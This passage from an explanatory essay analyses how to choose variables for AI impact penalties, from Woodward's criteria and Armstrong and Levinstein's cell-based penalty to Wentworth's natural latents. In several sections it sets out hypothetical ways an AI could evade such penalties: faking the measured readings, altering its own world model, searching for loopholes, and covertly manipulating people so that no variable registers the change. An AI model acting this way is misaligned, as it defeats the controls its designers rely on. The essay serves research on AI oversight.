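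The test doesn't apply to the disjunctive vase variable. The effects of its causes don't simply add together, because a vase is either intact or broken. The two facts it merges, whether the vase is broken and who broke it, are also not independent, because someone can have broken the vase only if it is broken.

### Finding causes and measuring harm

A variable that is good for finding causes may still be bad for measuring harm. Woodward's criteria mostly concern which variables depend on which, and Woodward notes that replacing each of two variables with a one-to-one function of itself doesn't change whether they are dependent. So replacing a particle's position with its cube makes little difference to whether the variable meets the criteria, but a large difference to a penalty that adds up changes in the variable. Moving the particle from 0 to 1 changes the cube by 1, while moving it from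 10 to 11 changes the cube by 331.

Merging values of v can hide a change in v but can't create one, because a function of v changes only when v does. With the inaction baseline, a penalty based on merged variables can therefore miss real changes, but it will never count a change if the agent has changed nothing.

Some variables are better for measuring harm than for finding causes. "Somebody in the house is injured" covers burns, cuts and broken bones. Its effects are ambiguous, because a burn and a broken leg need different treatment and keep people off work for different lengths of time. But a penalty based on it would discourage a robot from causing any of these injuries. Franklin-Hall's enormous disjunction would also work well in a penalty. A disjunction of every complete set of circumstances that leads to a broken vase would be useless for explaining why the vase broke, but it would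 be true exactly when the vase was going to break, so a penalty based on it would protect the vase.

Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that Woodward's criteria are hard to apply to many concepts in social science, because the concepts group different things together or people disagree about what they mean. "Harm" has both problems. People disagree about whether it includes offence or lost opportunities, and even the clear cases have little in common physically.

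Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, objects more generally that Woodward's criteria don't help scientists whose models have some aim other than causal explanation. Rice thinks scientists in most fields should start from the measurements, data and mathematical methods they have, and calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability". A robot's designer faces the same constraint, since a penalty can only use what the robot can measure or infer. But the easiest variable to measure may be a merged one, such as "the floor is clean".

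A designer can still use Woodward's method of choosing variables to suit a goal when the goal is to limit harm. The designer would look for variables that change whenever a person becomes worse off, and facts about vases, feet and flowers would help to identify them. But the designer would first have to say what makes a person worse off, which Woodward's criteria don't address.

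## Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track billions of variables

Woodward's criteria are meant for choosing a few good variables. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed using so many variables that it hardly matters if some are bad. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions, if not billions, of variables, and called the idea "twenty billion questions". Armstrong suggested an earlier version in a 2012 forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, with variables such as the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses.

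The list can include variables that few people care about, such as how fast Io rotates. If the list is long and varied enough, an AI might be unable to gain much power without disturbing at least one variable on it, and the designer would not need to know in advance which one.

### From variables to cells

Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if every variable on the list has the same value in both. For each cell, the AI estimates how likely the world is to end up there if the AI is on, and how likely if it is off. The penalty is the largest difference for any cell:

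R = max over all cells c of |P(c | AI on) − P(c | AI off)|

As with other impact penalties, the AI subtracts R, times a weight, from its task score. The comparison is a form of inaction baseline in which the AI never starts. To make "AI off" a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on. Otherwise, people's reactions to a running AI would make the two cases differ, whatever the AI did.

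The formula compares probabilities because even trivial actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins the election by that one vote. The AI could not have predicted this, so it estimated that Alice was about as likely to win whether it was on or off, and the breakfast adds almost nothing to R.

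Suppose the list has only two variables, whether a vase is intact and whether a mirror is intact. The vase and mirror stand on a shelf. The robot's straight path topples the shelf and earns 10 points, while a detour that touches nothing earns 9. A cat lives in the house, so the vase and mirror may break even if the robot is off.

| Cell | Robot off | Robot on, straight path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
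| Both intact | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Only the vase broken | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| Only the mirror broken | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| Both broken | 2% | 100% | 98 points |

The largest difference is 98 percentage points, so R is 0.98. With a weight of 3, the straight path is worth 10 − 2.94 = 7.06. The detour changes none of the probabilities, so it is worth the full 9, and the robot takes it.

### Recoding leaves the penalty unchanged

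Replacing "the mirror is intact" with "the mirror matches the vase", as in the shelf version of Miller's example, leaves R at 0.98. The cell "both broken" becomes "vase broken, mirror matches", but it contains the same worlds and has the same probabilities. The same holds for any one-to-one recoding of the whole list, because the formula does not depend on how many variables change. The vase variable that switches at noon causes no problem either, because the formula compares the two cases at the same time of day.

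Quantities that vary continuously are an exception. As Armstrong and Levinstein note, the designer has to divide them into ranges, and recoding them before dividing can change the cells. For example, we can describe the two particles from before, both at position 0, by U = P1 + P2 and V = 0.001(P1 − P2), each rounded to the nearest whole number. If a robot moves the first particle 200 units to the right and the second 200 to the left, U stays at 0 and V rises to 0.4, which rounds to 0. The world stays in the same cell, so the robot incurs no penalty. If we had rounded the positions themselves, the move would have changed the cell.

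The drawback of resisting recoding is that all cells are equally far apart. Between outcomes that are certain, the formula is the discrete metric, the only distance that doesn't depend on the choice of language. Suppose the cat moves out, so that without the robot everything is certain to stay intact. If the robot breaks the vase, all the probability moves to a different cell and R is 1. If it breaks both the vase and the mirror, R is still 1. If the list also includes the house, burning it down gives 1 too.

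In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considered two worlds with the same share prices, air pressure and sewage but different amounts of metal in the upper atmosphere. He wanted them to count as just as different as two worlds that differed in every variable. Otherwise one alarming reading could get lost among many normal ones, as when a guard reports that camera 5 is broken but no other camera shows an intruder.

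R therefore measures how likely a change is, not how bad it is. If the robot is certain to scratch a table, R is 1. If it takes a 50% chance of burning the house down and otherwise changes nothing, R is 0.5, so the robot gets a smaller penalty for risking the house than for scratching the table. Armstrong and Levinstein intended the penalty to have no upper limit, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so once the robot is certain to scratch the table, burning the house down as well doesn't increase R.

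This is a serious problem if the task is certain to change something on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest removing the intended effect from the comparison. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its advice if the AI is off. The penalty would then compare only worlds in which the recommended stock did better than all the others, which happens one time in a thousand without the AI. The AI is not penalized for being right, but is still penalized for other changes. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same method to everything an AI writes in a message, but warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

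### What falls inside one cell

If the only variable is the merged one, "intact, or broken by the agent", an intact vase and one the agent has broken are in the same cell, so the penalty R is 0. Adding more variables helps only if one of them distinguishes the two.

Merged variables can get onto the list because Armstrong and Levinstein do not require precise definitions. They suggest defining the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange as the output along a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, which still puts that world in a different cell from worlds where the exchange works normally, so the variable registers the exchange's destruction. But if an AI takes over the exchange and sends believable numbers down the wire, the variable behaves as it would have without the AI, because its definition merges a working exchange with a faked one.

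Armstrong saw this danger in 2012. *The mathematics of reduced impact* concedes that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely affecting any of the measurements, which "might all be hackable". The post adds that the measure works less well if it groups together worlds that people would find very different, or separates worlds they would consider virtually identical.

Armstrong and Levinstein also accept that an AI in control of the world could set the variables to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control. Armstrong therefore wanted to penalize the largest deviation at any moment. An AI that seized power on Monday and restored every reading by Friday would still be penalized for Monday's deviation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* applies a similar principle to office software. It checks whether the user authorized each change an agent made along the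 way, not only whether the final state is right.

Armstrong and Levinstein also met a grue-like concept elsewhere in their work, when they imagined two AIs, Alice and Bob, that each supply one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI has to keep its impact low only on the assumption that the other is off. With only one of the coordinates, the laser would miss and little would change, so both AIs supply theirs, and together they save the Earth. This fails if the AIs can see each other, so Armstrong and Levinstein considered letting each one learn a general concept of low impact from cases where the other is off. One concept that fits those cases perfectly is "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts". They wanted to exclude such concepts because they are disjunctive and artificial but, citing Goodman, found no easy way to tell them from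 natural ones.

### Twenty coin flips

Splitting makes the penalty smaller. Suppose the list contains only the vase, which has a 90% chance of staying intact if the robot is off and no chance if the robot takes the straight path. Then R is 0.9, and with a weight of 3 the straight path is worth 10 − 2.7 = 7.3, less than the detour's 9.

We now add a variable for whether a coin tossed in another town lands heads. The robot doesn't affect the coin. "Vase intact" splits into two cells, each with a 45% chance if the robot is off, and "vase broken" splits in the same way, so no cell's probability differs by more than 0.45. A second coin halves the largest difference again, to 0.225. The straight path is then worth 10 − 0.675 = 9.325, so two irrelevant coins are enough to make the robot smash the vase.

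In general, k fair coins multiply the penalty by 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one millionth for k = 20. The designer could compensate by raising the weight to about 1.2 million, but that distorts other comparisons. For example, if the robot placed all 20 coins heads up and left the vase alone, one cell's probability would rise from less than one in a million to 90%. The penalty for arranging the coins would be about a million times the penalty for smashing the vase.

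The effect could be enormous for the long list of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind. They point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and easily exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. Suppose a billion variables vary independently and the AI can predict each with 99% confidence. The most likely cell then has a probability of 0.99 to the power of a billion, which starts with more than four million zeros after the decimal point. R can't exceed the probability of the most likely cell, with the AI on or off, so it is practically zero unless the AI makes the world far more predictable. Real variables are partly correlated, which makes the effect less extreme.

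Some disasters make the world more predictable. If an AI destroyed everything the list measures, so that every reading was certain to be zero, one cell would have a probability close to 1, and R would also be close to 1. The formula would therefore penalize this disaster heavily, but it would hardly penalize one that left most variables as uncertain as before.

### Adding up the differences

Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work too. Armstrong's 2012 version adds up the differences over all the cells:

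R = ½ × the sum over all cells c of |P(c | AI on) − P(c | AI off)|

The factor of ½ is added here to keep the result between 0 and 1. With 20 coins, the vase's two cells become 2²¹ cells, and the probability of each differs by 0.9 × 2⁻²⁰. Half the sum is 0.9, the same as without the coins. Splitting a cell by something the AI doesn't affect divides its difference into smaller pieces that add up to the same total.

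Recoding leaves the sum unchanged too. Merging cells can reduce the sum, because a rise in one cell's probability can cancel a fall in another's, but can never increase it. Adding a variable to the list is the reverse of merging, so a longer list can never lower the sum, though it can lower the maximum, as in the coin example. The sum is also consistent with Armstrong's point about camera 5, since a single variable that is certain to change from its predicted value gives the full penalty of 1.

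The sum also reflects the size of a change to some extent when the outcome would be uncertain even without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein would leave the AI's own electricity use off the list, because it directly shows whether the AI is on, but would allow the whole county's use if the AI's share was too small to stand out from random variation. Suppose that without the AI the county is equally likely to use any whole number of megawatts from 100 to 109. If the AI adds one megawatt, the range becomes 101 to 110. Only the probabilities of 100 and 110 change, each by 10 percentage points, and the summed penalty is 0.1. If the AI adds ten megawatts, the summed penalty is 1 because the two ranges no longer overlap. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.1 in both cases. Beyond ten megawatts, the sum stops rising too.

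With a very long list, however, the sum can become large for almost any action. Suppose an AI raises the chance of heads from 50% to 50.01% for each of a billion independent coins. The expected number of heads rises by 100,000, which is more than six times the typical random variation, so the two distributions hardly overlap and the summed penalty is about 0.998. Nobody would care about such a change to any one coin, but the penalty for all of them together is nearly as large as for a certain catastrophe. If an AI had to leave tiny traces on much of the list, causing a catastrophe would then add little to its penalty. This is Arbital's problem of a penalty that every action maximizes.

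Naiff and Goel restate the proposal using distances between values. Their penalty is the largest change in any single variable, averaged over the AI's uncertainty. This distinguishes small changes from large ones, but the result depends on the units, as it did when we added up the changes in U and V. Irrelevant coins are also a problem, this time because they raise the penalty. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the comparison uses separate tosses of 20 coins for the actual world and the baseline, at least one coin will almost certainly differ. Smashing the vase and doing nothing then receive almost the same penalty.

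### Safety in numbers

Armstrong and Levinstein's main defence of imprecise variables is that there are so many of them. An AI attempting something drastic must satisfy all the constraints at once, so they expect each added variable to make a loophole harder to find. If each variable misses a disaster with probability q, independently of the others, all n miss it with probability qⁿ. Even if each one misses 99 disasters in 100, a thousand of them together miss only about one in 23,000.

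Armstrong had another reason to think that imperfect variables could be enough. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI makes paperclips and gets no credit for more than a thousand of them. Suppose a modest plan in an ordinary factory is expected to earn 999.9 points. Taking over the world to guarantee the last paperclip could then add at most 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1,000, any R above 0.0001 would make the penalty for the takeover larger than the gain, so the variables need to give only a slight sign of it. This margin disappears if we use the maximum and add 20 coins to the list, because R is then below 0.000001.

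The calculation with qⁿ also assumes that the variables fail independently. If all the readings reach the AI through one reporting network, whoever controls the network controls them all. Let s be the probability that the network fails or someone tampers with it. The chance that every variable misses the disaster is then

s + (1 − s)qⁿ

which never falls below s. With a 1% chance of a failed network, a billion variables still miss at least one disaster in a hundred.

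The AI's own model of the world is another possible common cause. Armstrong and Levinstein say that nobody has to measure the variables precisely, because the AI itself estimates R. But a mistake in its model could then affect every variable at once. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that an AI might change what the penalty means by modifying the part of itself that estimates probabilities or the part that prepares its inputs. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI has an incentive to alter its world model until it "believes" that its impact is low.

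A capable AI would also search for disasters that the list misses. With a thousand variables that each miss 99 disasters in 100, about 43 out of a million independently chosen harmful plans would get past all of them. An AI that could examine a million plans would probably find one. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a person trying to get around constraints written by people three standard deviations less intelligent. The commenter guessed that about 1% of attempts would succeed, so at a few days per attempt the person would find a loophole within a year. Another objection drew on the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Armstrong agreed that this was a good point, but still thought that having no obvious flaw was an advantage.

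### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a penalty of this kind could make an AI more dangerous. In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the side effects of its actions and keep the world on the course it would have taken without the AI. In one of his examples, an AI's answer to a question predictably leads a researcher to break up with their partner, and the AI then does everything it can to reunite them. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues saw putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt did the same thing on a small scale.

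Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task can earn at most 1 point and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI will never accept an expected penalty greater than 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty that is at least 1 for massive nanotechnology but small enough for some useful action that the AI will still take it. Christiano thought this feasible in simple cases, such as an AI in a sealed box for an hour, but doubted that it would work for an AI with more general uses.

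Armstrong conceded that Yudkowsky would be right if none of the variables registered the nanotechnology and the penalty averaged the deviations. He proposed using many variables that small disturbances affect unpredictably, and penalizing the largest deviation at any time. If the AI could predict its effect on even one variable, it would do nothing. He admitted this would not protect against "some types of miracle science".

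A numerical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the researcher's AI earns 1 point for a correct answer, the penalty weight is 3, and the list includes whether the couple stay together.

| What the AI does | Task score | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers, and the couple separate | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Answers and reunites them, and a variable registers how | 1 | 1 | −2 |
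| Answers and reunites them, and no variable registers how | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If some variable reflects the AI's methods, doing nothing scores highest, as Armstrong expected. If none does, the highest-scoring plan is to answer the question and secretly manipulate the couple, as Yudkowsky feared. Christiano pointed out that the AI can always do nothing, but in that case it would not choose to, because the manipulative plan scores higher.

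Armstrong's advice to add unpredictable variables also conflicts with the later formula. He wanted variables that respond predictably to large disturbances, so they are not all like coins. But a disaster that disturbs a few of them may leave millions of others as unpredictable as before, and under the maximum each of those reduces the penalty. The sum avoids this, although it can penalize harmless traces too heavily.

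The penalty has an advantage over measures of the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel point out that it concerns the state of the world, so it applies equally whether the AI does the damage itself or builds another machine to do it. Still, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Armstrong and Levinstein only as background and builds on a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Armstrong and Levinstein had themselves suggested comparing the AI's effect on many different goals instead of on cells.

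## Air molecules or average temperature: physically basic variables and natural abstractions

Someone has to write the list of variables, even if it has billions of entries. A designer could instead take the variables from physics, which can describe the air by giving the position and velocity of every molecule. But these variables fail the first of two test cases that the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan adapted from Arbital's discussion of low impact.

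### Two ways to cool a data centre

An AI that has to cool a data centre can cool the building normally, do nothing, or start an ice age, which is more efficient. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, tiny disturbances grow until they affect all of it, so almost any action eventually changes the position of nearly every air molecule. Normal cooling and an ice age therefore displace the molecules by the same amount, even though the designer wants normal cooling.

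Suppose normal cooling earns 9 points, the ice age 10 and doing nothing 0. Let the distance d be the share of air molecules that end up in a different place than they would have without the AI. Then d is about 1 for both kinds of cooling, so normal cooling scores 9 − β and the ice age 10 − β. The ice age is always ahead by a point, so no value of the weight β makes normal cooling the best choice. If β is above 10, the AI does nothing.

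Filan suggests using averages over regions. Let d now be the average change, in degrees, in the temperature of the world's regions. If the ice age lowers temperatures by six degrees and normal cooling makes no noticeable difference, the ice age is worth 10 − 6β and normal cooling 9. The agent then correctly prefers normal cooling for any β above 1/6.

The averages have to cover the right amount of time and space. Normal cooling also changes the weather on any given day, so a penalty based on Tuesday's temperature in Paris would be large for both plans. Averaging over thirty years mostly removes this effect. But a global average can miss large regional changes, because an AI could warm one hemisphere by ten degrees and cool the other by ten without changing the average.

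Another possible solution is to compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. The AI cannot predict where normal cooling will send a particular molecule, so the probabilities of the molecule's possible positions hardly change, whereas an ice age makes slow molecules more likely. But with so many molecules, tiny predictable changes in each could again add up to a penalty close to the maximum.

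In Filan's second case, almost any action causes some hurricanes and prevents others, while the total stays about the same. If the AI cools the data centre normally, the hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. It could instead send them into industrial countries until those countries can no longer emit greenhouse gases, which would make the data centre easier to cool. Suppose there are ten hurricanes whatever the AI does, and that without the AI all ten would hit other uninhabited places.

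| Variable | Change if the AI cools normally | Change if it aims the hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of hurricanes | 0 | 0 |
| Where each hurricane lands | 10 land elsewhere | 10 land elsewhere |
| Number that hit inhabited land | 0 | 10 |

The total does not distinguish the two outcomes, and the landing places are too detailed, like the positions of the molecules. The third variable works, but only because somebody thought to include people in it. Comparing the probability of a hurricane in each region would help if normal cooling scattered the hurricanes at random. If the cooling reliably sends them to particular empty coasts, both plans change those probabilities, and the measure again has to account for where people live.

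### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gives the best-known account of what makes some properties more natural than others. Every collection of things, however mixed, has a corresponding property, so most properties are useless for explaining why things resemble each other. Lewis argued that a small minority, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Things that share them really are alike, and they are the properties relevant to what things can cause. Other properties are less natural the more complicated it is to define them from the perfectly natural ones. Lewis ranked colours below mass and charge, and grue below colours.

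Lewis's ranking breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue" because it starts from properties like mass and charge, whatever words people use. For the same reason, it should rank "intact" above the vase variable that switches at noon.

But if a designer based an impact penalty on the most natural variables in Lewis's sense, the penalty would again measure changes in individual air particles, and the AI would start the ice age. This is no objection to Lewis, who was not trying to measure change.

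The designer could go further down the ranking, to variables such as the temperature of a gas, which has a fairly short definition because it is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' random motion. But the energy of the single fastest molecule and the average temperature of the whole planet also have short definitions, so the designer still has to decide which to use. In the hurricane case, the ranking puts the wrong variable higher, because "the total number of hurricanes" is easier to define from physics than "the number that hit inhabited land", which requires a definition of people.

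### Information that survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a different idea of what makes a variable natural, which he applied to impact in a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said that people care about effects on large-scale things, and that "we don't care about things affecting rattlings of molecules in the air". He therefore wanted to measure impact in terms of high-level abstractions, and thought a robust account of abstraction would provide a robust account of impact.

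A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different observers are expected to converge on. Wentworth's example was a water bottle. It contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

Most other details are useless to a distant observer because noise destroys them. Wentworth illustrated this with billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's path. An error of one nanometre grows to 1.7 centimetres after 24 doublings, but the total energy of the balls stays the same if they bounce perfectly.

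His telephone theorem generalises the idea. If an object is surrounded by nested spheres, and things directly affect only their neighbours, the object can influence the outside only through each sphere in turn. According to the theorem, information still matters far away only if it passes from layer to layer almost perfectly. The layers need not be round. If a house beams *The Simpsons* in one direction, the episode is an abstraction for everything in the beam's path and nothing else.

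We can try this on the spinning fan from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If the fan's speed wavers slightly, the angle of a marked blade now is almost useless for predicting its angle in an hour, but the speed now is a good guide to the speed then. For a clock, we can predict the position of the hands in an hour from their position now, which also matches other clocks. Applying the idea therefore gives speed for the fan and position for the clock, the same variables people would choose, without using any information about what people want.

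Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts: many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they mostly come from information that matters at a distance. As evidence, he pointed out that babies learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. Even a picture of nine black or white squares has 512 possible versions, which can be sorted into apples and non-apples in 2⁵¹² ways. A child who treated every sorting as a live possibility would have to see all 512 versions labeled. Children must therefore start with some idea of which groupings are worth naming.

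Some groupings depend on the purpose. Filan asked about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth replied that whales lie at the edge of both groups. Someone who studies the shape of their bodies should think of them as fish, but classing them as mammals is more useful for most of what biologists want to know.

### Two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned the idea into a definition. A latent variable is one that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain what they do see. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable. Then Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

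- Mediation: once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it in any moderately large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in a distant portion.

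The main theorem is that any variable meeting the first condition determines any variable meeting the second. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and we can work out R from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Λ, anything that depends only on X₁ is independent of anything that depends only on X₂. Since we can work out R from either, R must be independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if R has a single value for each value of Λ, so Λ determines R.

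Two natural latents for the same parts must therefore determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them differently. If Alice uses a natural latent, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers as long as his makes the two parts independent. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee, because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so each of these must determine hers.

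The results also hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers usually agree, except when the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty about one flip of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

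A natural latent doesn't always exist. For example, the vase and mirror that match nine times in ten have none if the vase is as likely to be broken as intact. All four combinations can occur, so the only variable we can work out with certainty both from the vase alone and from the mirror alone is a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the two independent. If we use "the vase is intact" as an approximate latent, someone who sees only the mirror is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the vase is intact.

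Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is more useful for weather. When some features of a system last and the rest get scrambled, the lasting features should be an approximate natural latent between the system's state now and its state much later. Climate is roughly like this, because once we know the season and the local climate, knowing today's weather does little to help us predict the weather a year from now. The definition therefore favours long-term regional averages over molecules, as Filan's first case requires.

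The hurricane case is harder. Satellite pictures, tide gauges and insurance records all show where a hurricane landed, so its landing place is the kind of fact the redundancy condition selects. But both plans change where all ten hurricanes land. The damage differs, since the hurricanes flatten factories under one plan and forests under the other, though forests contain natural abstractions too. Trees were one of Wentworth's own examples of things he cares about, along with his pants and windows.

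### Merging, splitting and recoding a natural latent

The two conditions exclude some bad variables that earlier tests failed to exclude. Let T be the planet's average temperature in whole degrees, which is 15 now and would be 9 in the ice age. Suppose long weather records from either hemisphere are enough to work out T, and the two sets of records are otherwise independent.

A variable that gives 15 and 9 the same value fails the mediation condition. If we know only that the temperature is "15 or 9", we can still infer from northern records of 9 that the southern ones will show 9 too. A variable that splits the values of T fails the other condition. For example, if we combine T with the result of a coin toss in a distant town, we can't learn from the weather records how the coin landed.

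The variable "intact, or broken by the agent" also fails. We can't work it out from either of two photographs of the shards, because neither shows who broke the vase. We can work it out from either of two videos of the accident, but then the variable fails the mediation condition, because we can learn more about one video from the other than from the variable.

This protection weakens when the conditions hold only approximately, which is nearly always the case in practice. Suppose the AI's model gives an ice age a probability of one in a million. Merging 9 with 15 then violates the mediation condition by only about 0.00002 bits, because the merged variable almost always means 15. The error for Carol's coin was nearly 3,000 times as large. A tolerance loose enough for useful abstractions can therefore also allow a variable that hides a rare disaster, and preventing such disasters is a major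 purpose of an impact penalty.

A recoded variable can be a natural latent even if the conditions must hold exactly. Let S equal T, except that S is 14 when T is 9, and 9 when T is 14. Each variable determines the other, so S is also a natural latent. But the ice age changes S by only 1, from 15 to 14, while one degree of cooling changes it by 6, from 15 to 9. If the penalty is based on T and has a weight of 1/2, the ice age is worth 10 − 3 = 7, less than normal cooling. If the penalty is based on S, the ice age is worth 9.5, so the AI starts it. Similarly, the vase variable that switches at noon meets the conditions whenever "intact" does, as long as everyone knows the time.

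The definition uses only probabilities, so, like Woodward's criteria, it can help choose which information to use in a penalty, but it does not measure how much that information has changed.

The redundancy condition also excludes things that exist in only one place. If a robot burns the only copy of a letter before anyone reads it, nobody can recover the words from anywhere else. A penalty based on natural latents might count the burning of the paper, but it would not count the loss of the words, however much they mattered to the intended recipient.

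### Dividing the world into parts

Everything so far depends on how we divide the observations into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on some division. They usually imagine parts at different places or times, but their proofs do not require this.

Suppose Carol gets 600 heads in her first batch and 610 in her second. She can estimate the coin's bias well from either number, so the bias is an approximate natural latent. If she instead records the sum, 1,210, and the difference, 10 more in the second batch, she has exactly the same information. She can still estimate the bias well from the sum, but she can learn almost nothing about it from the difference, so the bias no longer meets the redundancy condition.

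Similarly, if the parts are two photographs of Spirtes's first particle, the particle's position is a natural latent and the mixture C = 2P₁ + P₂ is not. But if the parts are the readings of two instruments that each measure C, then C is a natural latent and the position is not. A designer can require the parts to be separate in space, which is reasonable for gases and vases but harder to apply to a person's health or a country's economy.

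*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) describes a related theory by Sam Eisenstat and makes the same point about it: "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them". Eisenstat's theory starts from a set of questions that somebody wants to answer. Demski compares it to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose labels match a visitor's questions. The aim is for the clerk to carry as little text as possible. Facts that several answers share, such as the differential equations used in both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, then belong in their own notebook.

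Eisenstat proved that two nearly optimal ways of organizing the notebooks must approximately correspond. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Eisenstat's result covers descriptions with many pieces, but guarantees less about each piece. A piece in one description is guaranteed to match its counterpart only when taken together with the more general pieces above it.

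Miller's problem can still arise. In one of Gillen and Chiang's examples, points fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A description can record the centre of each group and then either the position of each cluster or its distance and direction from the group's centre. The two descriptions are equally concise. If a whole group moves, the first description changes in three places (the group's centre and the positions of its two clusters), while the second changes only in the group's centre.

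In other cases the pieces do not match up one to one. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down at random. Two people can summarize the walk by recording its height at different points, and each of one person's records is then roughly predictable from a few of the other's. Maps of regional temperature have a similar problem. Suppose one map divides the land into squares and another shifts those squares by half a square in both directions. If one square on the first map cools by four degrees, four squares on the second cool by one degree each. A penalty that counts regions that change by more than two degrees is 1 on the first map and 0 on the second.

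Some of the mathematics is also unfinished. Demski notes that a near-optimal set of notebooks does not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell want to show that whenever a partly random natural latent exists, so does one that the observations almost completely determine, because this would simplify the results on agreement. They announced a proof, but an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in it and calls the problem open.

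A related question is whether there is always one variable that contains everything approximately shared between two parts. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) offered a reward for a proof that there is, and a commenter replied with a sketch of a counterexample. In the vase and mirror example, if we tolerate an error of half a bit, "the vase is intact" counts as shared, since someone who sees only the mirror has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. With ten independent shelves, the state of each vase counts as shared on its own, but a variable that includes all ten has an error of 4.7 bits. The sketch still needs a proof that no other variable avoids this problem.

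### Whether different minds converge

The theorems show when two sets of concepts are translatable, but not that an AI will learn concepts that meet those conditions. As evidence that minds do converge, Wentworth and Lorell cite human language, the recognizable concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks, and a 2024 paper in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that more capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

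Part of the measured agreement was an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that images no longer matched their captions, repeating the whole comparison, and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced.

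After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still tended to match on which items were neighbours. If a vision network places certain photographs close together, a language network tends to place the captions of those photographs close together too. By chance, two lists of the ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 items would overlap by only 1%. The distances did not match between networks, even among close neighbours.

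*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity between language models fell from 0.875 before they reached a decision to 0.274 afterwards, on a scale that goes up to 1. Networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from how people build the networks, not from what the networks learn about the world. The networks in such comparisons also learn from photographs and texts that people made, so their agreement is weaker evidence about minds with different senses or training.

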